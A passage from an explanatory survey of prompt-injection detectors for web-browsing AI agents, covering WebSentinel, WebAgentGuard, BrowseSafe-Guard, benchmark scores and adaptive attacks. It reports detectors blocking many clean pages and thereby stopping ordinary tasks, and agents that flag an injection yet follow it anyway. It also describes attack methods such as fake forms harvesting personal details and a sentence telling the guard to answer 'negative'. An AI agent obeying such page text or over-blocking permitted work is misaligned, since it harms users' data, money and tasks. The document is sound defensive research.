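Other questions are for particular types of segment, such as whether a pop-up has a close button. WebSentinel flags the page if the model judges at least one segment to be contaminated.

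Comparing a segment with the rest of the page helps detect attacks that contain no suspicious wording. EIA, one of the attacks tested, adds a form or a copy of an existing field so that the agent types the user's personal details into it. The extra form can look ordinary on its own, but it is suspicious when the page already has one. Without the rest of the page, WebSentinel missed 49.7% of EIA attacks, up from 1.2%, and its false-positive rate rose from 1.3% to 54.8%. When the model was given the page without first extracting segments, it missed 62.3% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 39.5% of clean pages. The false-positive rates come from only 76 clean pages, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. Shortening the page hardly affected accuracy, and its main benefit was to cut the number of tokens by a factor of eleven.

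WebSentinel can only flag what it extracts, though, and none of the eight types covers ordinary paragraphs, which held 11,105 of the 38,675 injections in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, more than any other placement. Many of the patterns are also specific to certain websites. The comment patterns match the code of Reddit and GitLab, so someone would have to write a new one before WebSentinel could extract the malicious review in version A. It should handle version C well, since a neutrally worded form asking for a printer's model number is normal on a page that sells cartridges.

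### Adding the user's request and a screenshot

*WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that receives the user's instruction, a simplified text version of the page and a screenshot. The detector writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict on whether the page contains an injection.

The guard runs alongside the agent. At each step, both get the same observation, and the harness holds the agent's proposed action until the guard returns its verdict. If the guard finds an injection, the user must approve the action or the task ends. The guard's two versions took about 2 and 3 seconds per step, while the agents in the tests took between 5 and 8, so waiting for the verdict should rarely cause a delay.

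The guard is a content detector, of the form $D(x, u)$, rather than an action check, because it never gets the action as input. Its verdict still determines whether an action runs, so it can stop a harmless click on a page that contains an injection, and it will approve a harmful action on a page that looks clean.

To create the training data, the researchers had GPT-5 write web pages on 164 topics in 230 visual styles, with a user instruction for each page. They made attacked copies by inserting instructions from Stanford's Alpaca dataset at random positions. Training then had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the guard learned from 1,921 examples of reasoning and verdicts written by GPT-5. In reinforcement learning, it produced five answers for each of 3,454 further examples and earned a reward of 1 for a correct verdict in the required format, and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm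 compares each reward with the average of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If all five answers earn the same reward, the guard learns nothing from that example. This explains why the larger version, with 8 billion parameters, did not improve without the first stage. It did not reliably use the required format, so it got no reward to learn from.

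The user's instruction should help the guard when the right verdict depends on the task. However, the training data did little to train the guard to use it. The attacked and clean versions of a page came with the same kind of instruction, so the guard could get every label right by looking for inserted text. To learn that the task matters, the guard would need examples that pair the same page with different tasks and different correct answers.

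The data also left out the attributes of HTML tags, on the grounds that agents don't perceive them directly. But some agents read the accessibility tree, which browsers build partly from attributes such as labels for screen readers. These agents could receive a kind of injection that was absent from the guard's training data.

A detector that is a language model can also be attacked. Chen, Cao and colleagues added a sentence to attacked pages telling the guard to ignore its instructions and answer "negative". In most cases, the guard then detected more attacks, presumably because the sentence was so obviously an injection. The exception was the larger version on EIA pages, where recall fell from 93.7% to 90.2% when the sentence came at the end. This is a weak test, because an attacker could try many other sentences. The guard can also fail without an added sentence. In two failures the researchers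 examined, it identified the injection early in its reasoning, lost track of it and judged the page clean.

### Training on pairs of pages

BrowseSafe-Guard, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, consists of two detectors with 0.8 billion parameters each. One takes a page as HTML, Markdown or an accessibility tree, and the other takes a screenshot. Neither receives the user's task. Each scores the page, and a threshold converts the score to "flag" or "pass".

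The researchers wanted to avoid two problems. Large models given a written policy wrongly flagged many clean pages, about 19–28% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A detector trained on attacked pages from one source and clean pages from another can also fail, because it may learn to tell them apart by topic, layout or source. For instance, if most of the attacked pages came from forums, it might learn to flag forums.

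They therefore trained on 29,500 pairs, each made up of an attacked page $x^+$ and a control $x^-$, which is the same page without the injection. Both pages have the same topic, layout and legitimate instructions, so the detector can't use these to tell them apart. The text detector trains on a section around the injection and the matching section of the control, in each of the three text views.

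For a given input, the detector produces a logit $f(x)$, a raw score that can be any number. A logit of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of an injection, and higher logits to higher probabilities. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{BCE}(f(x^+), 1) + \text{BCE}(f(x^-), 0)\big] + \lambda \, \text{Softplus}\big(m - f(x^+) + f(x^-)\big),$$

with $\lambda = 0.75$ and $m = 0.5$ for the text detector. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a wrong or unsure classification. It equals $\ln(1 + e^{-f})$ when the correct label is 1 and $\ln(1 + e^{f})$ when it is 0. Softplus is the function $\ln(1 + e^{z})$, which is close to 0 when $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large.

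Suppose the detector gives the attacked page a logit of 1.2 and the control 0.9. These correspond to probabilities of 77% and 71%. The detector has ranked the pages correctly, but with a 50% threshold it would flag both.

| Part of the loss | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked page should score high | ½ × ln(1 + e^−1.2) | 0.13 |
| Control should score low | ½ × ln(1 + e^0.9) | 0.62 |
| Attacked page should score well above the control | 0.75 × ln(1 + e^0.2) | 0.60 |
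| Total | | 1.35 |

The control accounts for most of the classification loss because the detector gets that page wrong. The pair term is also large because the logits are only 0.3 apart, short of the target $m$ of 0.5. The slopes of the loss show how training would change the logits. The classification terms push the control's logit down with a slope of 0.36 and the attacked page's logit up with a slope of only 0.12, and the pair term adds 0.41 in each direction. If training moved the attacked page's logit to 3 and the control's to −3, the total loss would fall to about 0.05.

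The pair term depends only on the difference between the logits. If a page's "click here" buttons raise both logits by 2, the term doesn't change, so the detector can reduce it only by responding to the injection. But the term isn't enough on its own, because logits of 9.2 and 8.9 give the same value as 1.2 and 0.9, even though a logit of 8.9 would make the detector almost certain that the clean page was an attack. In use, the detector gets one page without a control to compare it with, so the classification terms have to teach it what counts as a high score.

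Softplus is still 0.69 when the gap reaches $m = 0.5$, and it keeps falling as the gap widens further. By contrast, $\max(0, m - f(x^+) + f(x^-))$ would be zero from that point on. Chen and colleagues don't report a detector trained on the same pairs without the pair term, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the term and how much from the pairs.

In use, nobody knows where the injection is, or whether there is one. The text detector therefore divides the page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, computes a logit for each window $w$ and takes the highest as the page's score:

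$$s(x) = \max_w f(w).$$

If four windows have logits of −4.1, −3.6, 2.3 and −3.9, the page's score is 2.3, the highest of the four. An average would be about −2.3, which would hide the one suspicious window. The overlap between windows also makes it less likely that a cut will split an injection, as can happen with BrowseSafe's separate chunks.

Taking the maximum has the same drawback as flagging a page for one bad segment, because a single odd window can cause a clean page to be flagged. Training may not fully prepare the detector for this. The clean text it learned from came from places where the other copy of the page had an injection, but in use it must also score every menu, legal notice and block of code. The researchers partly compensate by setting the threshold on scores for whole pages. They choose a separate threshold for each text view, using pairs set aside from the training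 data.

The screenshot detector works similarly, with $\lambda$ reduced to 0.5. It scores a small thumbnail of the whole page and overlapping full-width strips, each 1,536 pixels high, and takes the highest logit. Unlike the text detector, it trains on complete pages, the same kind of input it gets in use.

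## What detector scores show and what they leave out

Researchers usually sum up a detector's performance in one number, the F1 score. It combines recall with precision, the share of flagged pages that really contain an injection. With precision $P$ and recall $R$,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high, and many papers report it on a scale from 0 to 100. Precision depends on how common injections are among the test pages. About half the pages in the main web page benchmarks contain one. Injections are far rarer on the live web, so a detector with an excellent F1 score on these benchmarks can still be wrong about most of the pages it flags there.

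### The first benchmarks for web pages

Until late 2025, researchers had mostly tested detectors on chat prompts, emails and short documents. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 991 malicious pieces of text from published attacks on web agents and 2,707 harmless ones, along with about 3,000 images. The best single text detector was PromptArmor, a prompt for GPT-4o. It caught 96% of the malicious web text from one attack that used explicit instructions, and 61% of the malicious comments. It caught none of the text that worked without explicit instructions, such as some text from EIA, the fake-form attack. It also missed about 99% of malicious pop-ups, although GPT-4o caught 75% of them when given screenshots.

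Few of these detectors raised many false alarms on single pieces of text, but pages contain several. Overall, 2.48% of harmless comments were wrongly flagged by at least one of the text detectors. The pages had 6.7 comments on average, so Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated that about 15.5% of harmless pages would get a false alarm if the errors were independent.

BrowseSafe-Bench, which Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues released in November 2025, tests detectors on whole pages. It has 14,719 synthetic pages, 3,680 of them for testing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached an F1 score of 86.3, GPT-5 reached 85.5, and the researchers' own BrowseSafe detector reached 90.4. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 scored 36.0. About 98% of its flags were correct, but it flagged only 22% of the attacked pages.

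Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues also retrained BrowseSafe with parts of the data held back. It scored 93.5 on websites it had not trained on, 86.3 on unfamiliar types of attack, and 78.8 on attacks in unfamiliar places on the page. The detector therefore handled new websites well, but it depended a good deal on having trained on attacks in similar positions.

### Scores on BrowseSafe++

Both of those benchmarks used attacks that researchers had written, generated or taken from other studies. For BrowseSafe++, published in October 2026, Chen and colleagues took most of the injections from live websites. Of its 38,675 pairs of pages, 32,187 contain an injection that a deployed browsing agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. The other 6,488 reuse injections from BrowseSafe-Bench. The researchers kept the wording of each injection, but to protect people's privacy they had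 a language model rewrite the page around it. They set aside 9,175 pairs for testing.

Chen and colleagues compared their detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, with sixteen general models that worked from a written policy. The table shows results for four of the detectors. The recall figures are calculated from the F1 scores, accuracy and false-positive rates they report.

| Detector | Page view | F1 | False-positive rate | Recall |
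|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | HTML | 98.29 | 1.35% | 98% |
| | Markdown | 93.26 | 7.40% | 94% |
| | Accessibility tree | 92.98 | 5.77% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | 91.55 | 14.32% | 97% |
| | Markdown | 91.30 | 15.10% | 97% |
| | Accessibility tree | 91.55 | 13.82% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HTML | 86.50 | 4.03% | 80% |
| | Markdown | 84.89 | 3.77% | 77% |
| | Accessibility tree | 84.44 | 4.84% | 77% |
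| Llama 3.1 8B | HTML | 19.76 | 1.41% | 11% |

On HTML, BrowseSafe-Guard missed about 190 of the 9,175 attacked pages and wrongly flagged about 124 of the clean ones. GPT-6 Astra had nearly the same recall but wrongly flagged more than 1,300 clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged far fewer clean pages than GPT-6 Astra but missed about a fifth of the attacks. Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same false-positive rate as BrowseSafe-Guard, but only because it rarely flagged any page.

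BrowseSafe-Guard is also much cheaper to run. Chen and colleagues put its cost at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for the frontier models.

The detector's advantage shrinks outside HTML. On Markdown, its false-positive rate is more than five times as high as on HTML. A stricter threshold can bring that rate down to 0.88%, but it also lowers recall from about 94% to 84%. On HTML, a stricter threshold brings the false-positive rate down to 0.83% and lowers recall by less than one percentage point. The headline score of 98.29 is therefore a poor guide for an operator whose agent reads Markdown.

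The ranking of the general models also changes with the view. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML and lower on the other two text views. On screenshots, BrowseSafe-Guard's second detector scored 93.32, with a false-positive rate of 6.08%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did best of the four general models, with 78.70. GPT-5.4 nano fell from 78.43 on its best text view to 37.53 on screenshots. Chen and colleagues tested only fairly small models on screenshots, so the results are little evidence of how well GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would do.

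Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. Claude Fable 5.1 had a false-positive rate of 6.53% on the HTML pages it classified. If refusals count as flags, the rate is 23.57%.

BrowseSafe-Guard had a large advantage over the general models because it trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection as the test pages. Khodayari and colleagues found that most live injections reuse a few templates, so the test injections probably resemble the training injections closely. The rewriting may have added another clue, because the injection in an attacked page is original text, while a language model wrote most of the prose around it. A detector could learn partly to tell original text from rewritten text, which would be useless on a live page. Chen and colleagues report no scores on pages from outside the benchmark, so it's hard to know how much either factor matters.

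### One detector on five benchmarks

Prompt Guard 2 illustrates how much a detector's score can change between tests. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran Prompt Guard 2 and fourteen other detectors on three more datasets. Two contain tool outputs from simulated agents, and the third, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and programming answers.

| Benchmark | What Prompt Guard 2 (86M) examined | Recall |
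|---|---|---|
| WAInjectBench | Comments, messages, captions and other web text | 9% |
| BrowseSafe-Bench | Whole HTML pages | 22% |
| AgentDojo | Output from simulated email, travel, banking and chat tools | 69% |
| τ-bench | Records from a simulated shop | 58% |
| BIPIA | Emails, tables and programming answers | 10% |

The first two figures are for the detector's usual settings, and the last three are for a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate. That difference in method can't explain a range from 9% to 69%. The attacks in AgentDojo are mostly blunt orders to the model, which Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 to recognise.

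Other detectors' scores varied even more between benchmarks. PIGuard, an open-source classifier, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, both at a 1% false-positive rate. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA examples in PIGuard's published training data. None of the test's attack texts were among those examples, but they came from the same generator and were placed in the same kinds of document.

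PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu used in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack text it had trained on and 55.8% of those with one it hadn't, so training on a text did not help it detect that text inside a shop's product record. The detector from Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, catching 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. Liu found no examples from either benchmark in its training data, but its developers had trained it on injections inside documents and tool outputs.

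Liu also gave two general language models the user's request along with each tool output. The models caught between 54% and 78% of the injections at the same false-positive rate. Including the request may still be useful, but in this test it didn't make up for the lack of specialised training.

False-positive rates carried over better from one benchmark to another. A detector that flagged many harmless outputs in AgentDojo usually flagged many in τ-bench as well. These rates are therefore worth measuring on an agent's own traffic, especially because some errors are hard to foresee. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message containing only "Password updated." An operator could not easily have predicted this from PIGuard's false-positive rate on ordinary web pages and emails.

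These results suggest that BrowseSafe-Guard's score of 98.29 is a good estimate for HTML pages and attacks like those in the benchmark. They give no particular reason to expect the same score on a company's internal tools or a new kind of attack.

### How often a flag is right

Let $\pi$ be the share of pages that contain an injection, $R$ the detector's recall and $F$ its false-positive rate. The precision, or the chance that a flag is right, is

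$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi)F}.$$

Suppose one page in 1,000 contains an injection. Out of 100,000 pages, 100 would have one, and a detector with 98% recall would flag 98 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1.35%, it would also flag about 1,349 of the 99,900 clean pages. Only 98 of its 1,447 flags, or about 7%, would be correct. Its F1 score would be about 13, compared with 98.29 in the benchmark.

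| Pages with an injection | Correct flags per 100,000 pages | False flags per 100,000 pages | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in BrowseSafe++ | 49,000 | 675 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 980 | 1,337 | 42% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98 | 1,349 | 7% |
| 1 in 124,000 | 0.8 | 1,350 | 0.06% |

The last row uses the rate at which Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections in Common Crawl. That rate is probably too low for a working agent, since the search covered only set phrases on public pages. Nobody has published a good estimate for the pages that agents visit. If one page in 1,000 contained an injection, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct.

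Some evidence comes from a deployed system, the browsing agent that supplied pages for BrowseSafe++. Its existing classifier flagged about 603,000 pages over the year. Chen and colleagues added other pages that matched keyword rules, removed duplicates and had three language models vote on whether each page contained an injection. Only 58,036 pages passed. Even if the classifier had flagged all of them, at most about 11% of its flags would have been correct by that standard. The classifier wasn't BrowseSafe-Guard, and its operator may have set a low threshold for flagging, but the result is much closer to the third row of the table than to the first.

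Low precision matters less when false alarms do little harm. A bank that checks a suspicious payment may annoy a customer for a minute, but a browsing agent that loses a page may also lose the answer. If a detector wrongly blocks the shop in the printer example, the agent might find the same cartridge elsewhere, or it might recommend a more expensive one without the user learning why.

Long tasks make a false alarm likelier. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task that reads 30 clean pages is

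$$1 - (1 - 0.0135)^{30} \approx 33\%.$$

The same calculation gives 90% at BrowseSafe-Guard's usual threshold for Markdown and 23% at the stricter threshold. It gives 99% for GPT-6 Astra on HTML.

Errors aren't really independent, because pages from one site share a layout and often much of their text. A detector that flags a site's footer on one page will probably flag it on every page. Liu counted how many harmless tasks each detector would have blocked, which allows a rough check of the independence assumption. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and so would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks. With an average of 3.5 outputs per task, independent errors would have blocked about 70%. Another detector, ProtectAI v2, would have blocked 69.1%, compared with about 71% if its errors were independent. The estimate of one task in three is therefore probably somewhat high.

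Benchmarks may also underestimate the false-positive rate. The articles about prompt injection that set off many false alarms in Google's scan are largely missing from the clean half of BrowseSafe++. The researchers made each clean page by copying a page that the voting models had classified as containing a real injection and leaving the injection out. A model also had to approve each clean copy.

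Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to check the finished pages, and apparently to judge the clean copies. When the same model later classified the pages under the detection policy, it flagged between 21% and 28% of the clean ones. If it did make both judgments, its false-positive rate depends heavily on how the question is asked.

### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

A language model can work as a detector or as an agent, so Chen and colleagues could test whether the models that recognise injections also resist them. They gave each of fifteen models the Markdown view of the attacked test pages in two separate calls. In one, the model only classified the page. In the other, it carried out the user's task, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the model had followed the injection.

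The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these, or 74.15%, the same model had flagged the page in its classification call.

| Model | Recall on Markdown pages | Pages where the model flagged the injection and followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98% | 19.74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 15.83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 89% | 12.66% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 93% | 6.12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 2.90% |
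| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 1.97% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 1.59% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were almost equally good at finding injections, but Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the same injection ten times as often. A model's detection score therefore can't replace a test of how it behaves as an agent. On 18.95% of pages, Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, followed an injection that it had failed to flag.

The models had flagged 74.15% of the injections they followed, close to the average recall of about 78% across all fifteen models on these pages. The comparison is rough because it pools very different models, but recognising an injection in one call seems to have had little to do with resisting it in the other.

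One likely reason is that the model had instructions to look for an attack in the classification call, but to get things done in the task call. The agent's standing instructions were to complete every step with its tools without pausing for confirmation, and the user's message also told it to "complete everything that needs to be done". A cautious operator wouldn't write instructions like these, and they may have made the models more likely to do whatever a page instructed.

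The test also defined following an injection broadly. GPT-5.4 was instructed to count any movement towards the injected instruction. The tools were simulated, so an attempt to send an email counted even though no email could go out. Partial compliance also counted, such as adopting a tone or format that only the injection had requested. A stricter test on 1,024 of the benchmark's tasks gave much lower figures. Chen and colleagues ran the original injections in a sandbox with working tools and counted an attack only if it achieved its whole goal. The attacks succeeded 2.05% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.49% of the time against GPT-5.5.

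A flag doesn't prove that the model found the injection. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 21% of the clean Markdown pages, so it may have flagged some of the attacked pages for other reasons. That would weaken the claim that the model recognised the injections it followed, but not the finding that it followed them.

These results are a reason to act on the flag outside the agent, since a harness that removes a flagged page doesn't depend on the agent to heed the warning. Many of the removals will be unnecessary, though. GPT-5.5 flagged 97% of the attacked pages and seldom followed the injections in them, so a detector in front of it would mostly block attacks that were going to fail. Recall on the injections an agent would follow is more useful to its operator than recall on all injections, but benchmarks rarely report it.

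### Attackers who try again

All the scores so far are for fixed text. Chen and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on seven agents, with up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks.

The attackers had two main kinds of goal. An answer-only goal is to alter what the agent tells the user, and a state-changing goal is to alter something in an account, file or application. The percentages imply that about 700 of the tasks had answer-only goals and about 290 had state-changing ones.

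| Agent's model | Original injection | State-changing goals, after adaptation | Answer-only goals, after adaptation | All goals, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 7.90% | 40.57% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 28.52% | 81.43% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 59.45% | 86.00% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 83.51% | 96.86% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 82.13% | 98.00% | 93.55% |
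| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 90.03% | 96.86% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 91.41% | 97.00% | 95.41% |

An agent's resistance to the original injections poorly predicts its resistance to adaptive attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted the original injections better than Claude Sonnet 5, but fell to adaptive attacks more than twice as often. Kimi K2 was as resistant as Claude Haiku 4.5 to the original injections, but was the weakest of the seven agents against adaptive attacks. Chen and colleagues didn't run this test on the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may well do better.

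Attackers could change an agent's answer more easily than they could get it to change an account. The gap is widest for the two strongest agents, perhaps because their developers have trained them to be careful with tools. An attack that changes only the answer can still do harm, since a user who believes a false recall notice may buy the wrong cartridge even if the agent takes no action.

Chen and colleagues tested how much a detector helps by putting BrowseSafe-Guard in front of the agent that used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The agent read pages as Markdown, one of the formats on which the detector performs worse.

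| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the original injections | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Answer-only goals, within 64 attempts | 98.00% | 91.29% |
| State-changing goals, within 64 attempts | 82.13% | 66.67% |
| Clean tasks completed | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, but the number of successful attacks fell only from about 41 to 14. This may be partly because blocking a page can itself give the attacker what they want. Across the whole adaptive test, 14 attacks succeeded even though the detector had blocked the page, and some of them aimed to disrupt the user's task. The other 848 successes were on pages that the detector passed.

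The detector lowered the success rate by almost 19 points against an attacker with eight attempts, and by about half as much against one with 64. An attacker can probably make many attempts, because anyone can run a commercial agent on a private copy of a page and publish only the version that works. Agents also share weaknesses. Attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 284 of the 1,024 tasks, though Chen and colleagues had revised the attacks separately for each agent.

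BrowseSafe-Guard flagged 6.93% of the clean pages, and the agent's completion rate on clean tasks fell by 6.64 percentage points, so nearly every false alarm seems to have stopped an ordinary task. Whether the detector is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. If they are as rare as one page in 1,000, this agent would lose far more tasks to the detector than to attackers, although an attack that steals a password does much more harm than a false alarm that stops a search.

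Users would often see no sign that anything had gone wrong. The protected agent also completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 state-changing attacks that succeeded against it. An operator who watches for failed tasks would miss nearly all of these attacks.

BrowseSafe-Guard isn't unusually weak. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong et al., 2026) tested 10 defenses for agents that work from screenshots alone and 11 for agents that also get a list of the page's elements. The defenses included detectors, action checks and extra warnings in the agent's instructions. The attacks used ordinary-looking pop-ups, and the screenshot didn't show the button's harmful destination. With up to ten rounds of revision, the attacks succeeded in about 92% of cases on average for both kinds of agent. An attack counted as successful if the agent completed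 the harmful action, such as requesting the attacker's file or typing into a fake sign-in page, before the defense raised an alarm.

### Attacks that never entered the benchmark

Recall is the share of known attacks that a detector catches. The live injections in BrowseSafe++ passed through two filters before any detector was scored on them. A page first had to set off the deployed agent's classifier or match one of 25 keyword rules. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash then voted twice each, and Chen and colleagues kept the page only if at least four of the six votes were for an injection. About 5.3% of the candidates passed. The benchmark therefore omits attacks that neither the classifier nor the rules flagged, as well as attacks that the voting models misclassified as ordinary text.

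Suppose the filters let through a share $q$ of all attacks. If a detector's recall is $R_{\text{in}}$ on those attacks and $R_{\text{out}}$ on the rest, its true recall is

$$R = qR_{\text{in}} + (1 - q)R_{\text{out}}.$$

The benchmark measures only $R_{\text{in}}$. If $q$ were 70% and $R_{\text{in}}$ 98%, true recall could be anywhere from 69% to 99%, depending on how many uncollected attacks the detector caught. The lower part of that range seems more likely, because an attack that gets past one classifier and several language models will probably be hard for other detectors too. Nobody knows $q$, and it could fall as attackers learn which wording the filters catch.

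The training data has the same gap. BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on pages that had passed the vote, so it learned to match the judgments of the classifier, the rules and the three models. GPT-5.5 was used in the vote and was also one of the detectors tested, which probably raised its recall, because many of the injections it missed would have been removed before the test.

The filters also affect which kinds of attack are well represented. Misinformation is the attacker's goal in only 1,209 of the 38,675 pairs, possibly because attackers seldom spread misinformation this way, or because classifiers don't flag a lie without a command as an injection. Checkout pages, where an agent might spend the user's money, account for just 46 of the 9,175 test pairs, so a good overall score is little evidence that a detector works on them.

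Attacks also change. Chen and colleagues classified each live injection by type, position on the page and goal. They had seen 481 combinations of the three by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026. Because each injection has a date, researchers could train a detector on attacks up to a certain month and test it on later ones. Chen and colleagues recommend this test but don't report one.

Checking a random sample of pages by hand would avoid the filters, but at the rate Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, reviewers would have to read about 124,000 pages to find one injection. They could find missed attacks with less work by checking records of what agents have done. If an agent emails a user's order history to a stranger after reading a page that every detector passed, someone should look at that page again. To find such cases, though, an operator needs a way to tell which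 actions the user's request doesn't explain.

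## What it means for an action to be defensible

One way to find actions that a user's request doesn't explain is to compare what the agent did with what a careful person would have done. But careful people differ. Given the printer request, one would recommend the £14 cartridge straight away, and another would look at a second shop first. Content moderators have had this problem for years, since two of them can apply the same rule to the same post and reach different decisions. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, a study of moderation at Reddit, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) propose testing whether the written rules support the decision instead of whether people agree on it.

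### Deriving a decision from the rules

By this definition, a moderation decision is defensible if someone could derive it using only the content under review $C$, the rules $R$ (both the platform's and the particular community's) and the community's precedents $P$. A moderator who removes a post because the regulars would find it tiresome is using a premise from outside these three, even if it's true.

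Decisions fall into three levels. Take r/AskReddit, a large forum for open-ended questions, where the heading of Rule 8 forbids questions seeking professional advice. Here are three invented posts that a moderator removes:

| Post | Reason for removal | Level |
|---|---|---|
| "My landlord kept my deposit. Can I sue?" | Rule 8 | 1, robustly defensible: the rule plainly covers a request for legal advice |
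| "Lawyers, what should every tenant know?" | Rule 8 | 2, plausibly defensible: the heading may or may not cover general tips |
| "What's the worst flat you've lived in?" | Too negative | 3, indefensible: no rule mentions tone |

A language model does the grading. It receives $C$, $R$, $P$ and the decision $\hat{y}$, and it fills in five fields in a fixed order. For the question about tenants, with only the rule's heading to go on, the fields might contain the following:

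1. Reasoning: the post asks lawyers for guidance, which is a kind of professional advice.
2. Rule cited: Rule 8.
3. Weight of precedent (high, medium or low): medium, because moderators have decided similar posts both ways.
4. Inverse check, or whether the rules could also support the opposite decision: yes, if Rule 8 covers only advice about the poster's own situation.
5. Level: 2.

The order of the fields matters because a language model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. If it gave the level first, it could then choose a rule to fit that level. Requiring the rule first reduces that risk, though the model may already lean towards a verdict in its first line of reasoning.

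O'Herlihy and Català summarise a set of $N$ decisions with two numbers. If $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of decisions at levels 1 and 2, and $N_{\text{yes}}$ is the number for which the inverse check gave "yes", then

$$\text{defensibility index} = \frac{N_1 + N_2}{N}, \qquad \text{ambiguity index} = \frac{N_{\text{yes}}}{N}.$$

They suggest automating decisions only in communities where the first is at least 90% and the second at most 15%.

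The ambiguity index also counts many plainly wrong decisions as ambiguous. When a decision is plainly wrong, the rules usually support the opposite one, so the inverse check gives "yes". In repeated audits of one Reddit sample, the check gave "yes" for 86–91% of the indefensible decisions, and these made up about three in ten of all the cases counted as ambiguous.

### What the Reddit audits found

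The study covers more than 193,000 unenforced decisions that a model made about Reddit posts. The random sample comes from 398 communities and resembles ordinary traffic, while the balanced sample has extra contested cases.

| | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions audited | 26,902 | 19,899 |
| F1 for agreement with human moderators | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
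| Ambiguity index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| False negatives that were defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Decisions that matched the human's but were indefensible | about 6% | 5.8% |

A false negative here is a post that the model approved but a human moderator had removed. About four in five of these approvals were defensible, because either the rules allowed both outcomes or the human had applied an unwritten norm. The human may still have made the better decision.

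The 46.6-point gap between F1 and the defensibility index in the random sample is misleadingly large, because F1 ignores posts that both the model and the human approved, whereas the defensibility index counts them. The balanced sample allows a fairer comparison because O'Herlihy and Català report 6,760 disagreements in it, which means the model and the humans agreed on 66% of decisions. That agreement rate is 21 points below the defensibility index, while F1 is 33 points below it. Approvals are also easier to defend than removals, because most rules list what is forbidden and an approval only requires that the post break none of them.

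The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which O'Herlihy and Català audited the same 37,286 decisions on r/AskReddit against three versions of the moderators' rules: the headings alone, short descriptions, and the full text with exceptions and worked examples. As the rules became more detailed, the ambiguity index fell from 18.2% to 8.8% and then 7.4%, while the defensibility index rose only from 97.4% to 98.1%. For removals, the share at level 1 rose from 48.5% to 74.6%. The posts, the decisions and the auditing model stayed the same, so the changes must come from the wording of the rules.

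To check the auditor, 121 people rated 30 of the cases. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the audit's levels, where 1 would mean the same ordering. That is decent agreement, but with only 30 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8, and having many raters doesn't make up for having so few cases.

An auditor may also favour decisions made by a model like itself. According to an appendix, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite both made and audited the decisions in the balanced sample. O'Herlihy and Català argue that an auditor biased towards the deciding model would have produced a low defensibility index. This seems backwards, because such a bias would produce a high index, which is what they found. The r/AskReddit experiment answers the concern better, since a simple preference for the model's decisions wouldn't depend on how detailed the rules are.

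The auditor is also inconsistent on hard cases. The researchers ran it 1,000 times on each of 100 contested decisions, half of which they had picked for being unstable. It judged 44 of the 100 "indefensible" in more than 10% but less than 90% of the runs.

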